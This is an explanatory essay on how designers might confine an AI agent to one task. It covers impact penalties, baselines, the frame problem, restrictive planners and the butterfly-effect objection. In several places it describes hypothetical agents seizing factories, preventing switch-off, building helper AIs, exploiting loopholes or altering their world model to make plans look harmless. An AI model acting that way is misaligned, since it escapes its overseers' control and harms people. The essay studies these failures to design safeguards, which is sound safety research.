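# Defining the boundary of a task domain inside an AI agent's world model

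## What it means to confine an agent to a task

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, such as sending messages, running computer commands or moving a robot, in order to reach a goal. Confining an agent to a task means getting it to make one stated change in the world and leave everything else as it would otherwise have been. People hardly ever have to explain to each other what "everything else" means, but an agent's designer needs a definition that the agent can compute. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, have been proposing and criticising such definitions since at least 2012.

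A standard example is the order to paint all the cars on Earth pink, from *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a list of research problems on the online encyclopedia Arbital. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to control very capable AI. He wants an agent that will *just* paint the cars. It should not fill every reachable part of the universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car, or use microscopic machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done. It also should not build a second AI to do these things on its behalf. The Arbital page lists one more failure, white paint under a pink lamp, but in that case the agent has misunderstood the task itself, and no boundary around the task would help.

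An agent told to paint a house and change nothing else cannot obey literally. Painting uses up paint, the solvent evaporates into the air, and the owners notice the result. Even an agent that sits still gives off heat. The designers therefore have to specify which changes the order forbids. The agent's task domain is the part of the world it may change in carrying out its task. The agent cannot directly observe where this domain ends. It relies on a world model, an internal description of its surroundings that it uses to predict the effects of its actions, so the designers have to define the boundary in terms that the model contains.

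### Charging the agent for its impact

Giving an agent a modest goal helps confine it to a task, but isn't enough. The encyclopedia entry *task goal* describes an enchanted broomstick ordered to fill a cauldron at least 90% full with at least 95% probability. The broomstick can find a plan that meets this target, carry it out and stop. But the order doesn't prevent it from flooding the workshop while filling the cauldron, or from destroying the world afterwards.

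The usual remedy is to make side effects costly. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's objective as

U = u − μR

where u is the agent's score on the task, R is a number that grows with its effect on the world, and μ is a weight that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. The term μR is the impact penalty, and an agent with such an objective is a low-impact agent. The agent picks the plan with the highest U.

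Armstrong and Levinstein require that u have an upper bound and that the agent be able to get close to that bound without much trouble. To see why, suppose the agent's task is to paint the 1,000 cars in one town, and it is considering three plans.

| Plan | u with a cap (share of the town's cars) | u without a cap (number of pink cars) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint 990 cars in the ordinary way | 0.99 | 990 | 1 |
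| Seize the car factories, then build and paint a million cars | 1 | 1,000,000 | 500 |

With the cap, seizing the factories scores only 0.01 more than the ordinary plan and adds 499μ to the penalty. Any μ above about 0.00002 therefore makes the takeover worse than the ordinary plan, and any μ below 0.99 keeps the ordinary plan better than idleness, so the designers have a wide range to choose from. Without the cap, μ has to exceed about 2,002 to make the takeover worse than the ordinary plan. At that weight the ordinary plan scores 990 − 2,002, which is worse than doing nothing, so no value of μ gives the behaviour the designers want. The second condition also affects the usable range. If ordinary painting could reach only 0.3 of the capped score, the takeover would offer a gain of 0.7, and the range would shrink at both ends.

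The three plans follow the pattern of an earlier proposal by Stuart Armstrong, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013). He gave an agent a score of 1 for making at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise, and hoped that it would make one or two and leave the rest of the universe alone. In principle R has no upper limit, so the penalty grows without limit as intrusions get larger, but in practice some definitions cap R. The first measure that Armstrong and Levinstein propose is a difference between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty for even a takeover is at most μ.

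Outside an invented table, nobody knows the values of R in advance, so the designers would have to find μ by trial. They could start with a weight so large that the agent does nothing and lower it step by step until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein do not think this is safe. A million steps might have no effect, and the next might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. There may also be no useful range, if every visible action has consequences large enough to trigger the penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the agent may foresee long-term effects that its operators do not, so the operators could leave the safe range without noticing.

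### A baseline, a measure and a predictive model

The formula does not yet define R. Naiff and Goel break the problem into three choices that any definition of impact requires: what to compare the agent's world with, how to measure the difference, and which model to use to predict both.

The thing to compare with is the baseline, the course of events against which the agent's effects count as effects. Say a robot starts painting on Monday, it is now Wednesday, and the designers want to know its impact as of Friday. They could compare Friday's world with

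- the world as it stood on Monday;
- the Friday that would have come if the robot had been idle since Monday;
- the Friday that would come if the robot went idle now.

Each of these comparisons gives the agent bad incentives in some situations. For example, the Monday snapshot rewards it for undoing changes other people have made. The two later comparisons also need a null action, which is the action designers count as doing nothing. For a chatbot, this might be an empty reply. The choice is much less obvious for a self-driving car about to enter a bend, because a car that suddenly does nothing will crash.

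Armstrong and Levinstein chose as their baseline the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the agent on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X is the event that the signal gets through and ¬X the event that it does not, a low-impact agent is one for which the probable futures given X are "not too dissimilar" from the probable futures given ¬X. The definition works even though ¬X is very unlikely, because a conditional probability does not depend on how probable the condition is. If the signal did fail, however, the engineers would presumably try again, so the baseline would still contain the agent, switched on perhaps an hour later.

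A definition of low impact also needs a measure of difference. Counting displaced atoms does not work, because every action moves a great many of them and most of those movements matter to nobody. Naiff and Goel conclude that a meaningful measure has to depend on which changes people care about. This is awkward, because much of the appeal of low impact was that it might be definable without a theory of what people care about.

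The remaining choice is the predictive model, where designers' options are limited because no agent has access to the true laws of the world. The agent will compute both the baseline and its departure from it using an imperfect world model, so an error in the model becomes an error in the penalty. An agent that can alter its model also has a reason to change it so that its plans look harmless. In 2023 Naiff and Goel found little written on either difficulty, though they thought both were as important as the choice of baseline or measure.

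### The strawberry task and the hope of domesticity

Yudkowsky has a harder test case than the cars. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript, he asks an AI to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level, but not the molecular level. The copying is meant to make the task difficult, since the AI would have to invent new biotechnology, but it is clearly physically possible. He thinks most of the difficulty is in getting the strawberries "without destroying the whole damned universe". An agent that wants to be as sure of success as possible has reasons to build superintelligent helpers, keep anyone from switching it off, and build a fortress around the plate.

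Soares explains in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that copying a strawberry at the level of cells would show that the AI is capable, and that copying one at all, when it might have done something else, would show that its makers can direct it. Doing nothing else afterward would show either that the AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down, or that it has absorbed a delicate human sense of what inaction is. "Nothing else" needs a charitable reading here too, since the AI needs materials to make the strawberries. A fair version of the task would give the AI a stocked laboratory and ask it not to steer events outside.

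The hope of restricting an agent in this way is called domesticity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong used it in 2013, crediting Bostrom, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it widely known. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014) summarizes the argument that specifying how a superintelligent machine should behave in the world at large would require settling every trade-off in every situation that could arise. It may be easier to specify how it should behave in one situation, and to give it the motive to act only "on a small scale, within a narrow context" and by a few permitted means. Bostrom's main example is an oracle, a system whose only goal is to answer questions. Danaher objects that the machine's idea of a small scale has to match ours, which is itself a hard engineering problem. A participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence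 14* was surprised that Bostrom thought domesticity the easier route, given his earlier argument that an AI told to make exactly ten paperclips might cover the universe in computing equipment.

There are some reasons to side with Bostrom on this. Naiff and Goel point out that people who disagree completely about what is good can still agree about what is a big change. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree, designers can count an act as impactful if anyone would call it that. Counting too many acts as impactful makes the agent less useful but not dangerous, whereas a definition of human values has no similarly safe way to err.

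There is some reason to want a definition that people can inspect, even if the agent ends up learning it. In the discussion under the Arbital page, one participant proposed that a human should reject plans with huge side effects and that the agent should learn from the rejections, as it learns everything else. The reply was that a toy system might seem to learn the idea perfectly only because its test problems resembled its training problems, which would leave the dangerous case untested. Soares tells a similar story about a fictional company that trains its AI not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, then finds that the restraint disappears once the AI becomes capable far outside its training. He supports this with an analogy to human evolution, which he grants may not convince everyone.

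### What the agent can affect, does affect and aims to affect

An agent's "influence" can mean what it *can* affect, given its powers and the constraints on it; what it *does* affect, which includes every consequence of its actions, noticed or not; or what it *aims* to affect, either as its goal or as a means to it. The painting robot can drive through a shop window, does add a little solvent to the air, and aims only to change the colour of the cars.

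An agent can be confined in one of these senses and free in another. In Armstrong's 2013 thought experiment, an agent in a box full of useful machinery could easily escape and spread across the universe. The design succeeds only if the agent does not want to escape. Capability control restricts what an AI can do, while motivation selection methods, such as domesticity, try to shape what it wants. An impact penalty falls somewhere between the two. Arbital's *Limited AGI* classes low impact as a hybrid of limiting an AI and aligning it, because a penalty that worked would leave the agent with no wish to carry out larger plans.

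A proposed boundary may limit what an agent can affect, what it does affect, or what it aims to affect. Restricting the agent to a single text channel limits what it can affect, but does not restrict what a reader of the text might do. A penalty on changed variables applies to what the agent does affect, so it has to account for accidents. Removing the agent's motive to control something changes its aims, but the agent may still wreck that thing by accident.

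### Five requirements for a boundary

Whichever of these it restricts, a good boundary has to do five things.

1. It must allow the task. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the bare news that an AI had done something could spread and affect economic policy or the later development of AI. If the boundary forbids all such consequences of success, the agent can only sit idle.

2. It must forbid takeover, including takeover for the sake of tidiness. A commenter on Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed* (2012) predicted that an agent with a large penalty over the whole world would deploy nanotechnology everywhere to cancel its own accidental effects. Freezing everything within reach would also keep change to a minimum.

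3. It must survive chaos. Small disturbances grow, in the weather for example, until the far future differs in nearly every detail. If all of that counts, every action may incur the maximum penalty, and a penalty that is the same for every action no longer affects the choice between them.

4. It must survive a better world model. An agent that learns more physics will find effects it had not known about, and may stop describing the world in the terms the designers used. In Armstrong's 2013 design an agent that is cleverer than expected sees more impact in its plans and becomes more likely to do nothing, which is a safe way to fail. Other definitions may fail less safely, and Naiff and Goel ask that the agent's notion of low impact stay close to the human one as its model improves.

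5. It must survive a search for gaps. The agent looks for the plan with the highest score, and a loophole, a plan that satisfies the written boundary while defeating its purpose, may well score highest. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI might think of one that its designers cannot. They would like a proof that none remains, since designers who patch holes one at a time stop when they run out of objections, which can happen well before the design is safe.

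## The frame problem: saying what an action leaves unchanged

AI researchers had trouble getting a program to work out that most actions have few side effects long before anyone tried to penalise agents for them. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this in 1969, while describing actions in formal logic so that a machine could plan by proving theorems. In one example, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. They wrote down what looking up and dialling do, but could not prove that a conversation follows, because their formulas did not rule out the caller's telephone vanishing while he was reading the phone book. A logical description of an action has to state everything the action leaves unchanged, as well as what it changes, and they called this the frame problem.

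The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. One rule states that painting an object a given colour makes it that colour, and another that moving an object to a given place puts it there. Someone paints the object blue, then moves it to the garden. The two rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The designer therefore has to add two frame axioms, which state what an action does not affect: moving an object preserves its colour, and painting it preserves its position.

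Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N extra axioms to say so. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is up to 100,000 axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in the textbook slides *Actions*, put the figure at about 2 × M × N, because one axiom is needed to keep a true property true and another to keep a false property false. The designer would have to record, for instance, that an object keeps its colour when someone opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new prime minister of Canada.

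### One axiom per property

In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a much shorter way to write all this down. For each property, the designer lists the actions that can make it true and the actions that can make it false, and then assumes that the lists are complete. The result is a successor-state axiom:

F holds after action a if and only if a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make F false.

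Brachman and Levesque work through the property of being broken. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb that explodes next to it breaks it, and repairing it makes it whole again. If nothing else can break or mend anything, then

An object x is broken after an action a if and only if at least one of these conditions holds: a drops x and x is fragile, a explodes a bomb next to x, or x was already broken and a does not repair it.

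This axiom does not mention elections, so it implies that an election breaks nothing, and no separate axiom is needed to say so. The example with 100 actions now needs 1,000 successor-state axioms, 100 axioms for when each action is possible, and some axioms to establish that actions with different names are different actions. Each successor-state axiom stays short as long as only a few actions can change the property it describes.

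The saving depends on the completeness assumption. If the designer forgets that heat can crack a glass, the planner will prove that the heated glass is intact. The method also requires every action to have a definite outcome, and in its simple form it does not allow for events that nobody has named. Reiter's axioms solve the problem of writing down non-effects, but Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates this from the problem of inferring them. A program that needs a full description of the world after an action may still have to carry every unchanged property forward, one at a time.

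### Why "as little change as possible" picks the wrong history

A few years before Reiter's axioms, McCarthy tried a more direct approach that resembles the idea behind low-impact agents. His general rule was that a fact survives an event unless something about that fact and that event is abnormal. He then kept only the histories with a minimal set of abnormalities, meaning that no other history consistent with the axioms has a proper subset of them.

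Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the rule on a simple scenario now called the Yale shooting problem. A man, named Fred in later versions, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots him. The axioms state that loading the gun makes it loaded, that shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him, and that facts normally persist. Fred should die, but two histories pass McCarthy's test.

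| | Expected history | Unwanted history |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| What failed to persist | Fred's being alive, during the shot | The gun's being loaded, during the wait |

Both histories have exactly one abnormality, which is the minimum possible. If the gun is still loaded when the trigger is pulled, Fred dies, and if not, it must have become unloaded during the wait. Minimising change therefore does not favour either history, and the logic implies only that Fred is alive or dead at the end.

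Hanks and McDermott observed that the expected history comes from reasoning forward in time, assuming at each moment that things are normal and letting abnormalities happen as late as possible. That criterion gives the right answer here, but they doubted that it would in general. If several years passed between the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. They also complained that the general rule no longer served its purpose, which was to deliver the right conclusions by itself, because somebody now had to know those conclusions first and pick a criterion to match.

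Successor-state axioms avoid this problem. The axiom for "loaded" lists the actions that can unload a gun, and waiting is not one of them, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills Fred. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015), adds that Hanks and McDermott never tested Reiter's 1980 rule that a fact that held before an action still holds afterwards if nothing contradicts it. For years people thought the Yale example probably defeated this rule too, until work on logic programming showed that it could be made to work.

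The tie between the two histories shows a problem with defining low impact as the fewest changed facts. Under that definition, Fred's death and the unloading of a gun count equally. Logicians could choose between the histories by asking what causes what, since they only wanted to know what would happen. A designer of a low-impact agent would still have to decide how much worse a death is than an unloaded gun.

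### Indirect effects and relevance

Reiter's axioms cover the effects a designer has attached to each action, but many effects are indirect. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard, and a spoon that was resting in the cup comes out too. Working out such consequences is the ramification problem. The designer can state a general law, such as that things move with their container, and let the program derive these effects. This is more practical than listing a separate effect for the spoon, the teabag and anything else that might be in the cup.

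But general laws can bring the ambiguity back. Suppose a light is on exactly when two switches are both up. The first switch is down, the second is up, and the light is off. Someone raises the first switch. The law holds if the light comes on, but it also holds if the second switch drops and the light stays off. Each outcome involves one further change, so the number of changes does not distinguish them. To exclude the implausible one, the designer has to add causal information that the law does not contain: the switches control the light, and not the reverse.

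The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated these difficulties with a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

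Dennett used the name "frame problem" for this whole difficulty of planning in real time, and apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for borrowing it. Other philosophers have broadened the term further. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a system can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. If the robot with the tea-cup is making tea, the relevant change is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant change is the bare patch of shelf where the cup stood.

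Jerry Fodor argued that the robot cannot determine whether an action is relevant to a fact by examining only those two things. Anything else it knows might matter, and it cannot limit in advance what to consider. So it cannot tell when it has finished updating its beliefs, which Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

The Stanford Encyclopedia covers several replies to Fodor:

- Designers could write rules for what is relevant in each context. Hubert Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognise the context, which it could do only by features that are relevant in some wider context, and so on without end.
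- Computers can search enormous stores of facts quickly. A search engine finds every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. But the person typing has already decided that bananas and mandolins are what matter.
- People miss consequences too, as any novice chess player knows, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from a robot. Fodor answered that this does not tell anyone where the robot should stop looking.

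AI agents that learn from data, with no written rules of relevance, judge relevance well enough to do a great deal of useful work. Fodor's conclusion that there is a fundamental barrier to explaining this kind of thinking as computation therefore now looks too strong. But these agents have no test to confirm that they have found every consequence that matters, and a boundary that depends on an agent's predicted effects has the same weakness.

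Most planning programs that work with explicit symbols use a shortcut that Drew McDermott called the sleeping-dog strategy. They update the facts they assume an action has changed and leave the rest as they were. The tea-making robot updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, and ignores any spoon, since its goal does not involve one. This is a reasonable way to make tea but a poor way to confine an agent, because the boundary is mostly there to protect things that the agent's goal does not involve.

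### A planner with orders not to disturb

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was an early attempt to bound an agent's effects with the tools of logical planning. In one of its examples, a construction robot fills a pothole and leaves the steam roller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software robot told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files. Both robots achieve their goals, and nothing in the goals favours a more careful plan.

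Weld and Etzioni let users add two kinds of condition. A *dont-disturb* condition is one that the agent must never make false. Let W₀ be the description of the world when the agent receives its order, and W₁, W₂, … , Wₙ the descriptions after each of its n actions. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for everything that C could apply to and for every step j,

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ.

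A *restore* condition has to hold only at the end, and it gives way to the goal G:

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wₙ, or G requires C to be false.

The agent must therefore refuse an order that it can carry out only by destroying protected files. But it obeys an order that requires leaving a previously compressed file uncompressed, even though the result is untidy.

Both definitions refer back to W₀, so the agent does not have to repair what was already wrong. If a user wants all her files hidden from other people and one of them was visible at the start, the agent may leave it visible. Forbidding only new violations also keeps the rules from contradicting each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. No general procedure can always detect contradictions among absolute rules.

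To see how the planner uses a dont-disturb condition, take the rule that every file must either have a copy on tape or still exist on disk. The planner is considering deleting a file called paper.tex, which has no copy on tape. It checks the effects of the deletion against the rule, finds a threat, and has four possible responses:

- *Disavow* the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. It was not, because the file exists.
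- *Confront* it, if the effect occurs only under certain circumstances that the planner can prevent. Deletion always deletes, so this fails too.
- *Evade* it, by making the other half of the rule true. The planner can copy the file to tape first.
- *Refuse* the action and look for another way to free the space.

The agent either backs up the paper or leaves it alone. Each check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rule.

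Restore conditions are harder to enforce. The planner first finds a plan for the goal without regard to tidiness, then adds steps to clean up, such as compressing files again after searching them. If two actions would achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one that makes a permanent mess, the clean-up fails even though a tidy plan existed. Cleaning can also make a new mess, as when someone wipes crumbs off a counter onto a clean floor. But the clean-up did not fail in any of the cases Weld and Etzioni examined. They attribute this partly to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible. They also conjecture that most clean-up goals can be met in any order without undoing one another. Breaking eggs for an omelette is not reversible. They considered telling the agent to use as few eggs as possible, but it might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the fewest.

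They also considered extending the conditions to everyone, so that the agent would clean up after people and stop them from breaking the rules. They raised good objections to this themselves. The agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it might undo their unfinished work. It might also neglect its own task because it is watching for danger. A much more powerful agent with the same instructions would have a motive to control everybody to keep things tidy.

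### A boundary that comes with the description

Weld and Etzioni could keep their definitions simple because they made the usual assumptions of classical planning. The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, its actions have fully predictable effects, and nothing else causes any change. The last assumption removes the problem of choosing a baseline, because if the agent had stayed idle, the world would have remained as it was when the order came. They also required the description of each action to list every property it alters. For example, the description of moving a block must record that the block underneath is now clear, even though this follows from the move. They acknowledged that this sidesteps the ramification problem, and they listed the static world and complete information among the assumptions that later work would have to weaken.

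A classical planner needs no separate statement of its boundary, because the formalism defines whatever an action's description omits as unchanged. If the description of painting a car mentions only the car's colour, then in the model painting changes only the colour. Solvent in the air is neither a permitted nor a forbidden side effect, since the model contains no air. The boundary depends on the description rather than the world, so a designer who adds a variable for air quality moves it even though the robot sprays exactly as before.

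Fodor illustrated this point with an invented property. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so turning the fridge off changes a property of every particle in the universe. The assumption that things stay the same is reasonable because most actions leave most things unchanged, but that is no longer true if fridgeons are allowed. Logicians can write down the effect of the switch in a line or so, but they lack a principle for excluding such properties from the vocabulary. An impact penalty that counts changes needs the same principle, because otherwise it could penalize flicking a light switch as heavily as starting a war.

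Even with the right vocabulary, solving the frame problem would not solve the boundary problem, which is deciding which effects to permit. A solution to the frame problem would let an agent efficiently predict what an action will not affect. Weld and Etzioni's planner could make such predictions from its action descriptions, but people had to specify which effects to permit by writing the dont-disturb list.

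Suppose R1D1 had unlimited time and perfect knowledge of physics. It could work out every consequence of pulling the wagon out of the room, from rescuing the battery to scratching the floor and moving the air, but the list would not show which consequences its designers were willing to accept. R1D1 would also be worse off than the classical planner in one respect, because small disturbances grow and it would find that its action left hardly anything in the far future unchanged.

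## The butterfly-effect objection, and the reply that only foreseeable effects count

R1D1's trouble with the far future is the basis of a general objection to impact penalties. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every action disturbs its surroundings. A robot that paints a car also warms the air, and a robot that only thinks about painting still moves electrons through its transistors.
2. The surroundings include chaotic systems, such as the atmosphere, in which small disturbances grow until they are as large as the system allows.
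3. So every action eventually changes nearly everything that those systems touch.
4. So a penalty on change comes out about the same for every action.
5. A penalty that is the same for every action has no influence on which one the agent chooses.

The last step is simple arithmetic. If R has its maximum value, R_max, for both plan a and plan b, then

U(a) − U(b) = (u(a) − μR_max) − (u(b) − μR_max) = u(a) − u(b)

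and the penalty drops out. In the car-painting example, the ordinary plan scored 0.99 on the task and seizing the factories scored 1. If chaos brings R up to 1 for both plans, the takeover wins by 0.01 whatever the value of μ. Suppose the designers take idleness as the baseline, so that only doing nothing has R = 0. With μ above 1 the agent then stays idle, and with μ below 1 it seizes the factories. No weight gets the cars painted in the ordinary way. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent was never switched on, idleness doesn't escape the penalty either, because an idle agent still gives off heat.

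The penalty may work in testing, while the agent's world model is crude, but saturate only once the agent has learned enough physics to predict how far its effects reach.

### How fast a disturbance grows

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a famous model of chaos in 1963. It has only three equations, and in it a small error grows roughly exponentially. If an error doubles every three days, its size after t days is

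e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/3)

where e₀ is its size at the start. Say it begins at one part in a billion of its maximum. Thirty doublings multiply it by about 1.07 billion, so it is fully grown after about 90 days. In this kind of chaos better measurements always help. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds ten doublings, which is another 30 days of useful forecasts.

The real atmosphere seems to be much less predictable than this. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that three days is roughly the doubling time for errors in the position and strength of large low-pressure systems. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside clouds double faster still. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this sets a limit on forecasting that no improvement in measurement can remove. Palmer illustrates the limit with a computer model that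 divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes adds only three and a half days, if errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast. Halving them again adds less than two. However often the forecasters do this, the total never exceeds

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

A robot's cooling fan disturbs the air at the smallest scales, so its effects should spread through the weather within weeks, well before the 90 days are up. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes the stages. In areas with storms and rising air, the clouds in a disturbed simulation lose all resemblance to those in an undisturbed one within 6 to 12 hours. The differences then spread outwards through waves in the air and reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Nobody can run the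 real atmosphere twice, so all these figures come from theory and simulation.

A contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a 2019 online discussion, argued that a computer's waste heat changes the weather, which leads people to do things at different times, meet different partners and have different children. After a few generations the population would consist of different individuals, whether the agent had painted one car or conquered a continent.

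### Counting changes and measuring them

A penalty that counts how many variables the agent affects reaches its maximum even without chaos. If the agent moves a tin of paint, the tin's gravitational pull on everything else changes slightly, so every variable that a signal from the agent could reach counts as affected.

The obvious repair is to measure how far each variable moves and add up the distances. The tin's pull on the Moon then contributes next to nothing. But chaos eventually saturates this penalty too. Suppose it compares the temperature in a town on some day next year with what the temperature would have been without the agent. Temperatures there vary around the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. By next year the two temperatures are effectively unrelated, and two unrelated draws from this distribution (if it is a normal one) differ on average by

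2 × 5 / √π ≈ 5.6 degrees.

The expected gap is 5.6 degrees if the robot paints one car, and 5.6 degrees if it paints a thousand.

How completely a distance saturates depends on the variable. If the agent made the town ten degrees colder on average, the expected gap would rise to about 10.5 degrees, so a penalty on temperature would still discourage this to some extent, while a penalty on the positions of air molecules would not. In one scenario from Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, an AI system has to cool a data centre and can do so in the ordinary way or, more efficiently, by starting an ice age. Both plans rearrange the molecules of the atmosphere to the same extent. Filan suggests that the measure could use regional averages instead of individual molecules, which is a form of coarse-graining.

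### Comparing forecasts instead of worlds

Armstrong sketched a different reply in 2012. The agent should estimate how likely an outcome is if it is switched on and how likely the same outcome is if it is not, then subtract one probability from the other. He warned against estimating the difference between the two worlds directly, because an agent can be sure that switching it on will change where a hurricane strikes without having any idea where the hurricane will go.

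Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they don't think it should count as high impact, since many small things could have swung an election that close. They judge impact instead by what anyone could have predicted beforehand.

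This leads to a definition. A foreseeable effect is a change in the probabilities that a stated predictor assigns to outcomes when it learns of the action. For an outcome A, its size is

|P(A | X) − P(A | ¬X)|

where P stands for the predictor's probabilities and, as before, X means that the agent is switched on and ¬X that it is not. If the predictor gives Alice a 50% chance whether or not the AI makes breakfast, the foreseeable effect on the election is zero.

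To see why the order of subtraction matters, suppose one hurricane will strike next season and, without the agent, is equally likely to hit any of 100 regions. One agent paints cars, which disturbs the air but doesn't make any region more likely to be hit. Another steers the hurricane towards region 17.

| | Painting cars | Steering the hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that region 17 is hit | 0.01 | 0.90 |
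| Chance that any other given region is hit | 0.01 | about 0.001 |
| Largest foreseeable effect on any region | 0 | 0.89 |
| Chance that the hurricane hits a different region than it would have without the agent | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last row is the same for both agents because the hurricane's path without the agent is random. Whichever region the hurricane hits with the agent present, the chance that it would have hit that region without the agent is only 1 in 100. A penalty based on the last row is therefore saturated and is the same for car painting and weather warfare. A penalty based on the row above it is zero for the painter and large for the other agent.

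It may seem odd that an action can decide where a hurricane goes without changing any of the odds. A commenter on the online post *Does butterfly affect?* compares chaos to adding up a long list of numbers and checking whether the total is odd or even. Changing any one number from odd to even flips the answer. But news of the change is useful only to someone who knows about all the other numbers as well. Suppose there are 1,000 others, and for each one, independently, the predictor is 99% sure whether it is odd or even. Learning that the agent has flipped its own number changes the probability of an odd total by at most

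(2 × 0.99 − 1)^1000 = 0.98^1000

which is about two in a billion.

A butterfly's flap can leave the odds of a later tornado unchanged even for a predictor who knows everything about the surroundings. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, considers a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas a month later, and holds the rest of the weather fixed in every detail. "The butterfly flaps its wings" still covers a vast number of slightly different flaps, and those that lead to a tornado are finely mixed with those that do not. "The butterfly does not flap" covers a vast number of ways of not flapping, mixed in practically the same proportion. The tornado is therefore about equally likely in either case. The probabilities match exactly only for an idealised chaotic system in the limit of infinite time, but they become close enough for practical purposes much sooner.

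This helps the car-painting robot, since "paint the car" also covers a vast number of slightly different movements, but it would not help a robot that could work out the consequences of each exact movement and choose among them.

### How much the agent matters, and whether anyone could detect it

Armstrong and Levinstein propose two further measures that also rely on prediction. One of them treats an AI as low impact if the knowledge that someone switched it on is unimportant. Ordinarily, a forecaster wants to know all sorts of things about the world, such as who is president. If a powerful AI is about to take over, the most important thing to know is that it is running. They write the penalty as

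R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

where E is an expected value. Each u′ is a utility function, which scores futures by some standard, and S is a collection of other facts about the world. The maximum covers every utility function in a large set and every collection of facts drawn from another large set.

For example, let u′ count the homes destroyed by the hurricane. Region 17 has a million homes, every other region has 10,000, and the hurricane destroys all the homes in the region it hits. Without the agent, the expected loss is 19,900 homes, and painting cars does not change that. Steering the hurricane to region 17 raises the expected loss to 901,000.

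Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having the AI, or another superintelligence, pick a class of utility functions that probably includes everything humans care about. The designers would add others in case of gaps, and leave out any that directly score whether the AI was switched on. Letting an AI help choose the standards for its own penalty is an obvious weakness.

The collections of facts can bring the butterfly objection back. Suppose one collection includes the facts that all the other votes are tied and that the fickle voter will vote for Alice if and only if the AI cooks. Given those facts, switching on the AI decides the election. R is the largest difference for any collection of facts, so cooking breakfast incurs a heavy penalty. To avoid this, the designers would have to keep such detailed facts out of the set.

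The other measure is undetectability. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no surviving trace probably had a very low impact. They apply the same test to an AI by imagining an ideal predictor, with unlimited computing power, that examines the world perhaps 50 years later and tries to work out whether anyone switched the AI on. Ideally, the evidence would be equally likely whether or not anyone had. But such a predictor might always find some trace if it could examine everything, so they give it only a random sample of the data. R is the smallest share of the data at which the agent expects one hypothesis to make the sample more than ten times as probable as the other.

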